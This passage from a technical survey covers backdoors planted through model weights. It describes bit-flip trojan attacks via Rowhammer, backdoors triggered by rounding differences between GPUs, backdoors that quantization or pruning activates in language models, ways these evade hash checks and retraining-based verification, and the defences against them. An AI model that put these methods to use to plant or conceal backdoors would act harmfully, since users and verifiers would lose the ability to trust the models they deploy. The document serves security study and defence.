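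Sun and colleagues moved every weight in a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 by exactly 0.001, choosing only whether each went up or down. With random signs, accuracy stayed at about 94.3%. With signs taken from the gradient of the loss, it dropped to 36.1%. The two perturbations have the same maximum norm and the same Euclidean norm, so no limit on either norm could rule out one and allow the other. When the weights moved by 0.01, even random signs cut accuracy to 75.1%. Sun and colleagues wanted to break the network in general, whereas a backdoor has to leave ordinary inputs alone, but in both cases the effect of a small change to the weights can depend heavily on its direction.

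Evans and Tanner's test of their lower bound shows the same effect with a change that is neither random nor aimed at one picture. They trained a ResNet-18 so that pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, would switch on a backdoor, and then pruned it. For one picture, with a margin of 2.55 and an estimated Lipschitz constant of about 563, the lower bound on the weight change needed to alter its class was 0.0032. The network still gave the picture the same class when pruning had changed the weights by 0.073, about 23 times the bound, but gave it a different class at 0.091.

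Direction therefore separates a planted change from noise better than size does. A verifier who only measures distance treats both the same, and an attacker can choose the harmful direction. However, the factor of 72 assumes that noise is equally likely to point in any direction, which may not be true of the noise between training runs. If that noise stayed within 100 directions that included the harmful one, a change of 0.354 would typically move the margin by 1 instead of 0.14. A test based on direction would therefore need measurements of the noise between honest training runs.

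### One trigger, many inputs

Changing how a model classifies a single picture is much easier than planting a backdoor, which has to work on many pictures without affecting the rest. Suppose that ordinary pictures never use a certain direction in the space of 512 features, and that the trigger adds a component of length 4 in that direction to any picture. If the scores of ordinary pictures must stay exactly the same, the change to the weights can act only through this component. The 20 in the earlier calculation then becomes a 4, so the minimum change is five times larger. It is larger still if the attacker wants to redirect pictures from all nine other classes, because the target's score then has to gain 10 on each of them.

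| Goal | Smallest change | Typical effect on the margin of a random change of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Flip one picture | 0.354 | 0.14 |
| Flip triggered pictures of one class, spare ordinary ones | 1.77 | 0.70 |
| Flip triggered pictures of all other classes, spare ordinary ones | 2.37 | 0.94 |

The planted change still moves the margin by 10 in every row, so its advantage over a random change shrinks from a factor of 72 to about 11. Triggered pictures with a margin above 10 would keep their class, and the attacker would need a larger change to switch it.

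A few thousand ordinary pictures will usually make some use of all 512 directions, and then no change to this layer can redirect the trigger and keep every ordinary score exactly the same. The formula gives the closest compromise in that case. A real attacker doesn't need an exact match, because small shifts rarely change which class scores highest. Zhang and colleagues' second condition also helps the attacker: if the trigger relies on features that barely vary in ordinary data, the change has little effect on ordinary scores.

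In each of the three changes in the table, every class's row changes by a multiple of the same list of 512 numbers, so the change is a matrix of rank one. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent lists needed to build all its rows. A random change to this layer would have rank 10, the maximum. Evans and Tanner show that low rank is a general property of the smallest changes. If the attacker alters the outputs for *k* inputs and preserves the others, M has non-zero columns only for those *k*, so the rank of ΔW is at most *k*. The rank can stay low even when *k* is in the thousands, if all the triggered inputs need the same correction through the same component.

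A low-rank change can still be dense. In a hidden layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, a rank-one change can alter all 262,144 weights slightly, although just 1,024 numbers determine it. Counting the altered weights would not reveal this structure, but subtracting the original weights and computing the rank of the difference would. The theorem covers only the smallest change, however. Fine-tuning stops near the clean network without finding the nearest backdoored one, so its change may have a higher rank.

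### Backdoor directions in trained networks

Experiments on larger networks also suggest that a backdoor corresponds to a direction in weight space. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, for the same task with and without a backdoor, then subtracted the clean weights from the backdoored ones. When they added this difference to the clean network in growing amounts, the attack success rate rose sharply and clean accuracy stayed level. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) estimates the trigger's contribution to the weights of vision models and subtracts it, which removes the backdoor with little harm to the rest of what the model has learned.

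The size of the weight change along such a direction still matters. Pawlak and colleagues averaged one backdoored network with nine clean ones, which shrinks the backdoor's contribution to a tenth. An ordinary patch trigger then worked on only about 0.2% of images, but triggers designed around existing weaknesses of the original CLIP model worked on 27% of one set of images and 84% of another.

Backdoors of the same kind also changed the weights in similar directions. Pawlak and colleagues report cosine similarities of 0.39 to 0.72 between these changes, where 1 means identical directions and about 0 means unrelated ones. But the changes made by fine-tuning on a task resembled one another too, with similarities of 0.54 to 0.56. A verifier who found a weight change in a familiar direction would still have to work out whether the direction came from a backdoor or from the task.

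## Backdoors made by flipping a few bits in memory

An attacker who edits a model's file can set any weight to any value, but flipping a given bit in memory can change a weight to only one new value, which depends on how the computer stores numbers. The attacker compensates by choosing among millions of bits and designing the trigger around the ones that can be flipped.

### What one flip does to a weight

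Many deployed models store each weight in eight bits, as a whole number of steps between −128 and 127. All the weights in a layer share one step size. The bits stand for −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the number of steps is the sum of the values whose bits are 1. Flipping the lowest bit moves the weight by one step, and flipping the top bit moves it by 128 steps. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.5 and is stored as 127 steps, one step is about 0.004. Flipping the top bit of a weight stored as 20 steps then changes it to −108 steps, which moves the weight from 0.079 to −0.425. No flip can take a weight far outside the range the layer already covers.

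The 32-bit floating-point format has no such limit. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent and 23 hold a fraction, and the weight equals

± 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

The table shows how five different bit flips change a weight of 0.75. All but the first come from *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025).

| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
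| Last fraction bit | 0.75000006 |
| Second fraction bit | 0.875 |
| Sign bit | −0.75 |
| Last exponent bit | 1.5 |
| First exponent bit | 2.5 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping one of the last bits of the fraction does almost nothing by itself, although Möller and colleagues use bit flips to adjust how a network's results round. Flipping the first exponent bit makes the weight so large that it usually ruins the network. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps all eight exponent bits and shortens the fraction, so a flip can change a weight by just as much.

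### From 84 flips to one

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Accessing one row rapidly and repeatedly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows enough to flip a stored bit. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program alter memory it has no permission to write to, as long as it runs on the same machine.

Researchers first used bit flips to break networks. In *Bit Flip Attack Crushing Neural Network With Progressive Bit Search* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. In *TBT* (2019), they then proposed Targeted Bit Trojan, a way to plant a backdoor by flipping bits. The attacker needs the network's weights and a small set of ordinary images, but not the training data.

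TBT uses gradients to rank the last layer's input features by how strongly their weights affect the target class. It then fits a trigger, a small square patch, that drives the top-ranked features to high values. Finally, it retrains only the weights that connect those features to the target class, and the attacker flips the bits that differ between the old and new weights. On an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, 84 flips in 24 weights gave an attack success rate of 91.93%. But clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 82.28%, and Rakin and colleagues needed 413 flips to keep it at 89.09%.

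TBT adjusts a fixed number of weights and does not minimize the number of bit flips. *ProFlip* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) changes one weight at a time and stops once the trigger works often enough. It ranks weights by the gradient multiplied by how far each weight can still move. Twelve bit flips across two weights were enough to backdoor the same kind of network.

In OneFlip, Li and colleagues reverse the order, choosing the weight first and then fitting a trigger to it. In their example, a weight in the last layer connects one feature to the target class, and a bit flip raises it from 0.75 to 1.5. The feature is about 0.1 on an ordinary picture, so the flip adds only 0.075 to the target's score. The trigger raises the feature to 10, so the flip adds 7.5. As with the smallest changes to one layer, the backdoor relies on a signal that is weak on ordinary inputs.

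| Attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | Format | Flips | Weights changed | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT, fewer flips | 8-bit | 84 | 24 | 91.93% | 91.9%, 82.28% |
| TBT, more flips | 8-bit | 413 | 97 | 93.23% | 91.9%, 89.09% |
| ProFlip | 8-bit | 12 | 2 | 97.9% | 93.1%, 90.3% |
| OneFlip | 32-bit | 1 | 1 | 99.96% | 87.45%, 87.44% |

OneFlip also succeeded on at least 99.3% of triggered images with three other networks, including a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Part of its advantage comes from the number format. When Li and colleagues adapted TBT to 32-bit weights, it needed about 2,050 flips, probably because a slight adjustment to a 32-bit weight changes many of its fraction bits. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents an attack that also needs only one flip,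 but on quantized models, which store their weights with fewer bits.

The number of flips needed also depends on the strength of the trigger, so a low count can mean that the trigger causes much of the misclassification by itself. ProFlip's trigger sent 51% of images to the target class before any bit had flipped, compared with the roughly 10% expected from a harmless patch. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the patch from 9.76% of the image to 11.82%, three flips in a single weight were enough. With a patch covering 6.25%, they needed 42 flips.

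### What real memory allows

These counts assume that the attacker can flip exactly the chosen bits and no others. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, tested what happens without that assumption on three memory modules of the common DDR4 type, from three manufacturers. (They list the counts of 84 and 12 under ResNet-20, a smaller network, but the original papers report them for ResNet-18.)

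One obstacle is that few memory cells can be flipped. Roy and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 0.05%, and the locations of the vulnerable cells differ even between two modules of the same model. Computers assign memory in pages of 32,768 bits, so the page that holds the chosen weight has to be placed on a physical page with a vulnerable cell in the same position as the bit to be flipped. On the three modules, 7.1%, 36.7% and 60.9% of pages had at least one vulnerable cell.

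A memory module with more vulnerable cells offers more places to attack, but it also causes more unintended flips, because the disturbance affects other vulnerable cells in the same page. In a network with 32-bit floating-point weights, one unintended flip in an exponent can hurt the attack more than the planned flip helps it.

When Roy and colleagues ran OneFlip on a ResNet-20, it worked well on the memory module with the fewest vulnerable cells. On the other two modules, clean accuracy fell from 90.21% to 77.7% and 64.2%. On VGG-16, it fell from 93.34% to between 52.5% and 75.2% across the three modules. The attack success rate in these five cases was between 67% and 86%. These tests may understate OneFlip's success rate, because Roy and colleagues gave every method a trigger of the same size and position, whereas Li and colleagues let theirs spread over the image. But the loss of clean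 accuracy doesn't depend on the trigger, and it would make the tampering easy to notice.

The paper's own attack, ROBBIN, starts from a map of all the flips that a particular memory module will produce. It tries different placements of the model's pages in memory and keeps those where the combined flips strengthen the backdoor without lowering accuracy too much. With both networks and in both number formats, the attack success rate was near 90% on all three modules and clean accuracy stayed above 83%. ROBBIN needed many more flips, however, between 70 and 86 for the 8-bit ResNet-20. An otherwise similar version that ignored unintended flips could not raise the success rate above 50% without losing accuracy.

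Here too, much of the success comes from the trigger. On one module, the trigger alone redirected 62% of images for the 8-bit ResNet-20 and 49% for the 32-bit version. Flipping the bits raised these figures to 95% and 90%.

*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) extended the method to computers whose main processor and built-in graphics processor share memory. A program on the main processor corrupts the weights, and the graphics processor then computes with them. Across three networks in two formats, the attack success rate averaged 88.9%, with 70 to 1,701 bit flips. Average clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 86.3%. The drop ranged from half a percentage point for the 8-bit VGG-16 to 11 points for a 32-bit ResNet-50.

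The experiment used a single Intel desktop processor from 2017. It assumed that the attacker could map the memory's weak cells in advance and briefly pause the victim's program, which takes more than sharing a machine with it. So there is good evidence that bit flips can plant a working backdoor on real hardware, but not that an attacker could do this on any given server.

### Damage and targeted changes in language models

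Most bit-flip attacks on language models only damage them. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, compare several, including one that reduced an 8-billion-weight Llama model's scores to zero on all three of their tests with a single flip. Users would notice that immediately. Another attack, PrisonBreak, uses fewer than 25 flips to make a model comply with harmful requests. That is more useful to an attacker, but it changes the model's behaviour in general, not only when a trigger is present.

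The damage from a single flipped bit depends heavily on the model and the bit. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) simulated single flips in three language models, using several methods to pick the bits. Of the 64 flips that one method chose in Mistral-7B, 62 cut accuracy at least in half. The same method found no flip in Gemma-2-2B that cut accuracy by even a tenth. A check of accuracy alone would miss some flips in a Llama model, which left its accuracy on a multiple-choice test almost unchanged but made it give the same answer, usually "A", to more than half the questions.

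Guo and colleagues aimed for something closer to a backdoor. They searched for bit flips that would make a model give chosen false answers, such as "Mount Chimborazo", to two questions, one about the first US president and one about the highest mountain. Their search ranks bits by gradient and by the size of the change, then favours those that do the least harm on unrelated text. Three models gave the false answers after 3 to 14 flips. Plausible false answers were much easier to plant than invented ones. One model needed 4 flips for a real president and a real mountain, but 32 for the made-up names "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon".

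Planting two false answers seems to have made the 8-bit Llama model get many other questions wrong. After the attack, it scored 0.36 on a test of general knowledge. The same model scored 0.61 after PrisonBreak's 50 flips, so the unaltered model could presumably do at least that well.

These are very narrow backdoors, if each question counts as its own trigger. An attacker cannot add such a trigger to an arbitrary prompt the way one can paste a patch onto any image. The closest result for images is in *Targeted Attack Against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2021), where about seven flips on average made a ResNet-18 misclassify one chosen, unmodified picture. Guo and colleagues describe their attack as the first targeted one on large language models, but Roy and colleagues cite TrojBits, a 2023 attack on transformer-based language models.

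### Why checks on the file miss a flip

Garg and colleagues changed very many weights by at most 0.005 each. OneFlip changes one weight, always to a value between 1 and 2, so the change is between 0.5 and 2 in both the maximum norm and the Euclidean norm. Its maximum norm is at least 100 times that of Garg and colleagues' change. Its Euclidean norm is comparable to the 1.51 that Zhang and colleagues measured for a backdoor made by ordinary fine-tuning.

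A verifier who compared the weights in memory with the originals would spot such a change immediately, but most checks don't examine the weights in memory. Flipping bits there after release doesn't change the stored file's hash. Retraining the model doesn't help either, because the verifier compares the result with the published weights, which are clean. Roy and colleagues point out that reloading the model from disk also removes both the backdoor and the evidence of it. An auditor who suspects tampering and loads a fresh copy will therefore examine a clean model.

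One exception is a flip during the last stage of training, which Li and colleagues note would end up in the saved file. Whether repeating the training would reveal the change depends on the norm used to measure the reproduction error. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. If honest runs differed by 0.001 in every weight, the error would be 3.32 in the Euclidean norm, and a flip that added 0.75 to one weight would raise it only to about 3.40. In the maximum norm, the same flip would raise the error from 0.001 to about 0.75.

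### Checking the weights in memory

The most direct defence is to hash the weights where the model uses them. Wang, Roy and Fei computed a reference hash in advance and compared it with a hash of the weights in shared memory, just before the graphics processor started work. If the two differed, the program refused to run the model. These are the median times the check took:

| Network, 8-bit | Size of the weights | Time for one check |
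|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 262 KiB | 2.42 ms |
| VGG-16 | 14.3 MiB | 111 ms |
| ResNet-50 | 24.3 MiB | 206 ms |

The hash covers every weight, so it detects one flip as reliably as 1,701. Hashing runs at roughly 120 MiB per second, and the time grows in proportion to the size of the model. A language model with eight billion 16-bit weights would take about two minutes. A faster processor or a parallel hash would shorten this, but these measurements do not show by how much.

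Wang, Roy and Fei ran the check only once, when the model started, so it would miss any later flip. Repeating the ResNet-50 check every minute would take about 0.3% of the time, and a flipped bit could go unnoticed for up to a minute. A single check of the large language model would take more than a minute at the measured speed.

Checking only the most exposed weights would take less computation but be less reliable. OneFlip and TBT alter the last layer, which holds just 5,120 weights in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. In VGG-16, however, Chen and colleagues found the most vulnerable parameters in an earlier layer. The check also has to cover the copy of the weights that the model uses. Separate graphics cards hold their own copy, so hashing main memory does not detect flips on the card. A 2025 attack called GPUHammer targets graphics card memory.

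Other defences try to prevent the flips. Roy and colleagues kept a ResNet-20's weights off every page known to contain vulnerable cells. Clean accuracy returned to 91%, and the attack success rate fell to what the trigger achieves without any flips. On their three memory modules, this would make between 7.1% and 60.9% of the pages unusable for weights. Chen and colleagues suggest storing the most vulnerable layer as smaller matrices whose product gives its weights, so that the weights an attacker would choose are never stored directly in memory. This cut ProFlip's success rate on one ResNet-18 from 97.9% to 73.7%, even with 111 flips, but on a VGG-16 the rate still reached 90.4%.

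Error-correcting memory repairs some flips automatically. Li and colleagues say it makes Rowhammer harder but remains uncommon in consumer machines, and Guo and colleagues cite an attack that gets around it. Researchers could at first cause flips in only one of ten modules of newer DDR5 memory, but a later attack works reliably on it.

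## Backdoors triggered by differences between chips

Möller and colleagues alter a model before release so that the kind of graphics chip it runs on triggers the backdoor. The altered model classifies a chosen input correctly on one kind of chip and incorrectly on another, without any patch or other mark on the input. Every user runs the same file with the same hash, whereas bit flips tamper with only one running copy of a model.

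A company might develop on smaller chips and run its finished system on more powerful ones. An attacker who supplies the model could make it misclassify a chosen input only in production. If an investigator later repeats the input on a development machine, the model gives the right answer.

### A tie that rounding decides

Chips add numbers in different orders and therefore round differently, but this rarely changes a classifier's answer, because it can do so only when the top two scores are almost equal. For example, if a picture's scores for "cat" and "dog" are both about 10 and differ only in the last digit, which is a difference of about a millionth for 32-bit numbers, a slightly different rounding can change which is higher. The attacker therefore has to shrink the gap between a picture's top two scores to the size of a rounding error without affecting the classifier's answers for other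 pictures.

The loss has three parts:

- The first is the margin of the chosen input, which is zero at an exact tie.
- The second penalises any class that scores higher than the original one, so that the answer stays correct on the chip that runs the training.
- The third is the squared Euclidean distance from the original weights, which limits the effect on other inputs.

This training produces a near-tie but doesn't control which side of it each chip falls on. Gradients can't guide that choice, because rounding errors change in jumps. Möller and colleagues therefore try many slight variations of the model and keep one on which the two chips disagree. Some variations reorder neurons, which changes the order of the sums but would have no effect in exact arithmetic. Others flip five bits of the weights. On a Vision Transformer, the near-tie alone made the chips disagree in 56% of attempts,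 and adding both kinds of variation raised this to 96%.

Möller and colleagues do not report the size of the weight changes in either norm. The smallest change that produces a tie is also the smallest that can flip the class, so the minimum of 0.354 calculated earlier for one picture with a margin of 10 and an edit to the last layer would apply here too. Reordering neurons makes the change harder to measure, because a verifier who subtracted the weights position by position could find a large difference between two networks that compute almost the same function.

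### Tests on five Nvidia set-ups

The experiments used ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a Vision Transformer, all trained on ImageNet. The five set-ups were an H100, an A100, an A40, a Quadro RTX 6000, and an A100 running under Nvidia's virtualization, which divides one chip among several users. For each pair of set-ups, Möller and colleagues made 100 attempts, each with a new random picture and a fresh copy of the model.

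With 32-bit numbers, every attempt on EfficientNetV2-S succeeded. On the Vision Transformer, the average success rate for each device was between 94% and 98%. On ResNet-18, every attempt succeeded except those between the two A100 set-ups, which always failed because the two set-ups' results on this network were identical to the last bit. With 16-bit numbers, the average success rates outside that pair were at least 99.75%.

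So the attack needs some difference between the chips, but a very small one is enough. The difference doesn't have to arise in the layer the attacker edits. When Möller and colleagues changed only the first layer of the Vision Transformer, the success rate fell only from 96% to 95%, even though some pairs of chips compute that layer identically. A verifier therefore can't locate the edit by finding the layer where two chips' results diverge.

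The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, which would be a loss of 0.14 percentage points for a classifier with 70% accuracy. The attacker can also make a single device give the wrong answer while the others stay correct. This worked in at least 90% of attempts on the two convolutional networks and in 64% to 93% on the Vision Transformer.

However, this backdoor works only on the exact pictures the attacker chooses in advance, while an ordinary patch trigger works on almost any picture. The success rate fell as the number of chosen pictures rose. It stayed above 50% for up to four pictures, but the attack was ineffective with more.

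### Breaking the tie

Möller and colleagues recommend that users change the weights slightly before deployment. A single step of fine-tuning on 256 ordinary images removed nearly all the backdoors, presumably because it moved the two scores apart by more than a rounding error. Running a 32-bit model partly in 16-bit arithmetic, known as mixed precision, was less reliable. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked:

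| Defence | Vision Transformer | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision | about 25% | about 10% | about 20% |
| One step of fine-tuning | 5.98% | 0.34% | 0.00% |
| Three steps of fine-tuning | 0.62% | 0.22% | 0.00% |

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so they no longer match the publisher's hash. Anyone who relies on signed files then has to sign and protect the new version.

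Adding noise to the input also helps to stop the backdoor, once the noise exceeds about 1,000 times the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. For a pixel value between 0.5 and 1, that threshold is about 0.00006, far less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Changing the number of inputs that the chip processes together had unpredictable effects. In some set-ups the backdoor still worked nearly every time, and in others it worked in about half the cases, a fifth of them or almost none.

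Another approach is to make the chips give identical results. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of addition in every sum in a language model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic. An A100, an L40S and an H100 then gave identical results in all seven test cases. With Nvidia's standard routines, no case matched on all three chips, even in 32-bit arithmetic, although the largest difference was five millionths of the output's scale.

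Cooper and colleagues did not test backdoors, and their method leaves attention and normalization to other code that may still differ between chips. Making only the linear layers identical would probably not stop the attack on the Vision Transformer, since that attack worked with whatever small differences remained.

### Backdoors that compression switches on

Users often compress a model before running it, most commonly by quantization, which changes the arithmetic much more than switching chips does. An attacker can exploit this because many different models round to the same compressed one. For example, if a format stores only multiples of 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3, so the attacker can move the original weight anywhere in that range without affecting the compressed model.

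Egashira, Vero and colleagues first applied this to language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). They train a model to misbehave and work out the range within which each weight still rounds to the same value. Then they train the bad behaviour away, moving any weight that leaves its range back to the edge. This is Garg and colleagues' method with a separate limit for each weight. The published model behaves well until it is quantized, when its weights round to the same values as the malicious model's.

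One attacked model, Phi-2, wrote secure code in 98.0% of tests at full precision but in only 18.5% after 8-bit quantization. The original model scored 78.2%, so the attacked version looked safer at full precision. Another attacked model, Gemma-2b, mentioned McDonald's in 0.13% of its answers at full precision and in up to 74.7% after quantization.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) trained translation models to confuse "friendly" and "hostile" in military messages. The researchers measured no such errors at 16-bit precision. After quantization, one model inverted 83% to 85% of the terms and the other 56% to 82%. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extended this kind of attack to the popular GGUF formats, *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) to pruning, and *AGENTQ* (2026) to language models that act as agents.

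A user who repeats the compression and compares hashes will find nothing wrong, because nobody tampered with that step. The backdoor is in the published weights, and the rounding during compression activates it.

### Low-rank compression and a safe limit

Evans and Tanner built backdoors that respond to low-rank approximation, which replaces a weight matrix with the closest matrix of lower rank. They trained image classifiers to recognise pictures with a white square correctly at full rank, but to assign them to the attacker's class when the last layer's rank was reduced. Compression without the square does not trigger the backdoor.

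| Network and data | Rank of last layer | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10, then 8 | 85.9%, then 85.1% | 10.1%, then 96.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10, then 8 | 93.7%, then 93.3% | 10.0%, then 98.4% |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 10, then 8 | 92.4%, then 91.6% | 10.3%, then 98.1% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 200, then 190 | 58.3%, then 57.2% | 0.7%, then 99.4% |

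The success rates at full rank are close to chance for 10 and 200 classes. The attack on Phi-2 was less well hidden, with a success rate of 45.5% at full rank. That rate rose to 86.0% when Evans and Tanner cut the rank of one layer in each block from 2,560 to 1,500.

The mechanism is easiest to see in the last layer. Its matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a size σ, an output direction u and an input direction v. Compression drops the smallest pieces, which lowers a picture's margin by

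s = Σ σ (δ · u)(v · z)

where the sum covers the dropped pieces, z is the picture's feature vector, and δ is 1 for the top class, −1 for the runner-up and 0 elsewhere. The class changes if s is larger than the margin. A picture whose features have no component along the dropped input directions keeps its scores exactly. The attacker has to arrange for triggered pictures to depend on the dropped pieces and for ordinary ones to depend on the rest.

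The lower bound on harmful weight changes described earlier also shows how much a network can be safely compressed. In Evans and Tanner's pruning test on one picture, removing 10% of the weights could lower the margin of 2.55 by at most about 1.61, so the class could not change. From 11%, the bound no longer ruled out a change, and the class changed at 17%.

This limit is hard to use as a general safeguard because it rests on an estimate of how sensitive the scores are to the weights, and it holds for only one picture. A verifier who doesn't know the trigger can't compute the margin of a triggered picture. The limit also doesn't carry over to other models. When Evans and Tanner repeated the ResNet-18 training, 10% pruning gave an average attack success rate of 41% with a standard deviation of 49 points. This spread means the backdoor was almost fully active in some repetitions and dormant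 in others.

### Disrupting the rounding

A user can add dither, which is random noise, to the weights before compressing them. This moves many weights out of the ranges on which the attacker relied. Egashira and colleagues tested it on Phi-2:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Secure code after 8-bit quantization | Score on a coding test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.0001 | 32.6% | 47.0% |
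| 0.001 | 97.5% | 47.8% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

The right amount of noise removes the backdoor without visibly harming the model, but ten times less leaves most of the backdoor in place and ten times more ruins the model. A user who doesn't know what the attack does can't measure how much noise is enough.

In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) compared defences on four small language models. Against three attacks that use rounding ranges, noise of 0.001 cut the average success rate to 11% or less in every setting. A newer attack inserts a few very large weights so that quantization rounds many others to zero. Noise reduced that attack's success rate only from 68% to 59%.

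Seo and colleagues' own method reduced this to 0.33%. It runs each layer in full and compressed form on the same inputs, finds the directions in which the outputs differ most, and restores the full-precision result along them. In three test cases, correcting the 32 leading directions in each layer removed the backdoor completely, while correcting 32 random ones left success rates of 12% to 85%. When they used only the leading direction of the raw weight difference, the attack still succeeded 30% of the time on average, so the largest part of a weight difference is not always the harmful part. They did not test an attacker who knows the method and keeps the output differences small on ordinary inputs.

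### Testing the model as it will run

Egashira and colleagues advise users to test the compressed model itself. This should work well when the bad behaviour appears in ordinary use, as with the McDonald's advertisements. But users have to test the exact format they will deploy. Evans and Tanner made a VGG-16 whose attack success rate was about 13% at both 32 and 8 bits but 90% at 4 bits. Results can also differ between formats with the same number of bits. Dardini and colleagues attacked one translation model with 8-bit quantization in mind. That model inverted 46% of the terms in one 4-bit format and 5% in two others.

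Testing on the production chip would not reveal the backdoor of Möller and colleagues unless the tester also tried the chosen picture. An investigator who already suspects a particular picture has an easier task, because the picture's top two scores are nearly tied on every chip. That narrow margin should look suspicious even on a development machine that classifies the picture correctly.

Disagreement between chips does not prove tampering. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the accuracy of unaltered language models, running in a 16-bit format, varied by up to 9% on a mathematics test across 12 set-ups. Results can vary even on a single chip, because the order of parallel sums can change. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, found that this can be enough to make a model misclassify an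 unaltered input, and that an attacker can influence the order through other workloads.

A verifier who compares results from different chips therefore has to allow some numerical error. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that in the BF16 format this allowance leaves room for harmful changes to a network's intermediate values. With 64-bit arithmetic, the differences between honest results become negligible, so the verifier can set a much tighter limit.

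## Checking released weights by repeating the training

A verifier can look for tampering that happened before release, which a signed hash cannot reveal, by repeating the declared training and comparing the weights. Repeating a whole run takes as much compute as the original, and noise can make the new weights differ from the original ones almost as much as an unrelated model's would. Published protocols therefore divide the run into short segments and repeat some or all of them.

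### Proof-of-Learning

Most later work builds on the protocol from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021). It was designed to settle disputes over who trained a model and whether a hired worker really did the training, not to find backdoors. But both disputes require checking whether particular weights resulted from particular training, and someone looking for a planted edit needs to check the same thing.

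The trainer keeps a log. Training proceeds in steps, each of which updates the weights using one batch of examples. Every *k* steps, the trainer saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights. For every step, the log also records which examples were in the batch, a signature of their contents, and settings such as the learning rate. When training ends, the trainer encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date. The verifier then works through it:

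1. Check the starting weights. If the trainer claims to have started from random weights, a statistical test compares them with the declared distribution. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs a log of its own.
2. Choose the segments to repeat. In each epoch, which is one pass through the training data, these are the few segments in which the weights moved furthest.
3. Load the checkpoint at the start of a chosen segment and train for *k* steps on the recorded batches with the recorded settings.
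4. Measure the reproduction error, here the distance from the result to the trainer's next checkpoint, and reject the log if it exceeds the tolerance in any segment.

Suppose the trainer saved checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 1,100. The verifier loads the first, repeats the 100 steps and gets weights at a distance of 0.02 from the second. With a tolerance of 0.05, the segment passes. The verifier starts the next segment from the trainer's checkpoint at step 1,100 rather than from its own result, so the difference between the two runs starts again from zero.

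The first check matters because honest training that starts from backdoored weights may leave the backdoor in place. The test for random weights is sensitive enough that it rejected the weights of a ResNet-20 after an average of seven training steps and those of a ResNet-50 after one, when both networks were still barely better than guessing. But the test doesn't help a company that fine-tunes someone else's model. That company needs a log from the original trainer, who may not have kept one.

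Jia and colleagues choose a tolerance between two measured distances. It has to be larger than the reproduction error of any honest segment, and it should be smaller than the reference distance. The reference distance is the average distance between two networks of the same design trained on the same data, but from different random starting weights and with the data in a different order. They divide each reproduction error by this distance, so 0 means identical weights and 1 means the weights are as far apart as those of two separately trained networks. As a rule of thumb, they suggest a tolerance equal to the average size of a few training updates.

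This normalisation can make a generous tolerance look strict. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the reference distance is 71.4 in the Euclidean norm, so a normalised tolerance of 0.03 allows a distance of 2.1, which is more than the 1.51 that ordinary fine-tuning needed to plant a backdoor in another CIFAR-10 classifier. The reference distance measures how far apart unrelated networks are, which is useful in a dispute over ownership but has no particular connection to how far an attacker needs to move the weights.

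### How far honest runs drift apart

Jia and colleagues trained the ResNet-20 for 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in total. They then repeated the training with the same starting weights, data order and settings. The unnormalised distances in the first three rows are their normalised errors multiplied by the reference distances.

| Training repeated | Euclidean norm, normalised | Euclidean norm | Maximum norm, normalised | Maximum norm |
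|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Whole run, deterministic settings | 0.569 | 41 | 0.307 | 0.82 |
| Whole run, ordinary settings | 0.955 | 68 | 0.769 | 2.1 |
| Two unrelated runs, for comparison | 1 | 71.4 | 1 | 2.68 |

Two training runs that started from the same weights and used the same data ended with weights 95.5% as far apart as those of unrelated networks. A verifier would therefore learn almost nothing by comparing only the final weights.

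The error also grew faster than it would have if the noise at each step had been independent. Independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of steps. For 78,000 steps that is a factor of about 280, which would turn a normalised error of 0.001 into 0.28. The measured error was more than three times that, which fits the finding of Kwok and colleagues that training amplifies small differences, especially early on. Jia and colleagues prove that the entropy of training, a measure of how many paths it could take, grows in proportion to the number of steps. They assume that the noise at each step is independent and has the same distribution, and their result doesn't predict a distance.

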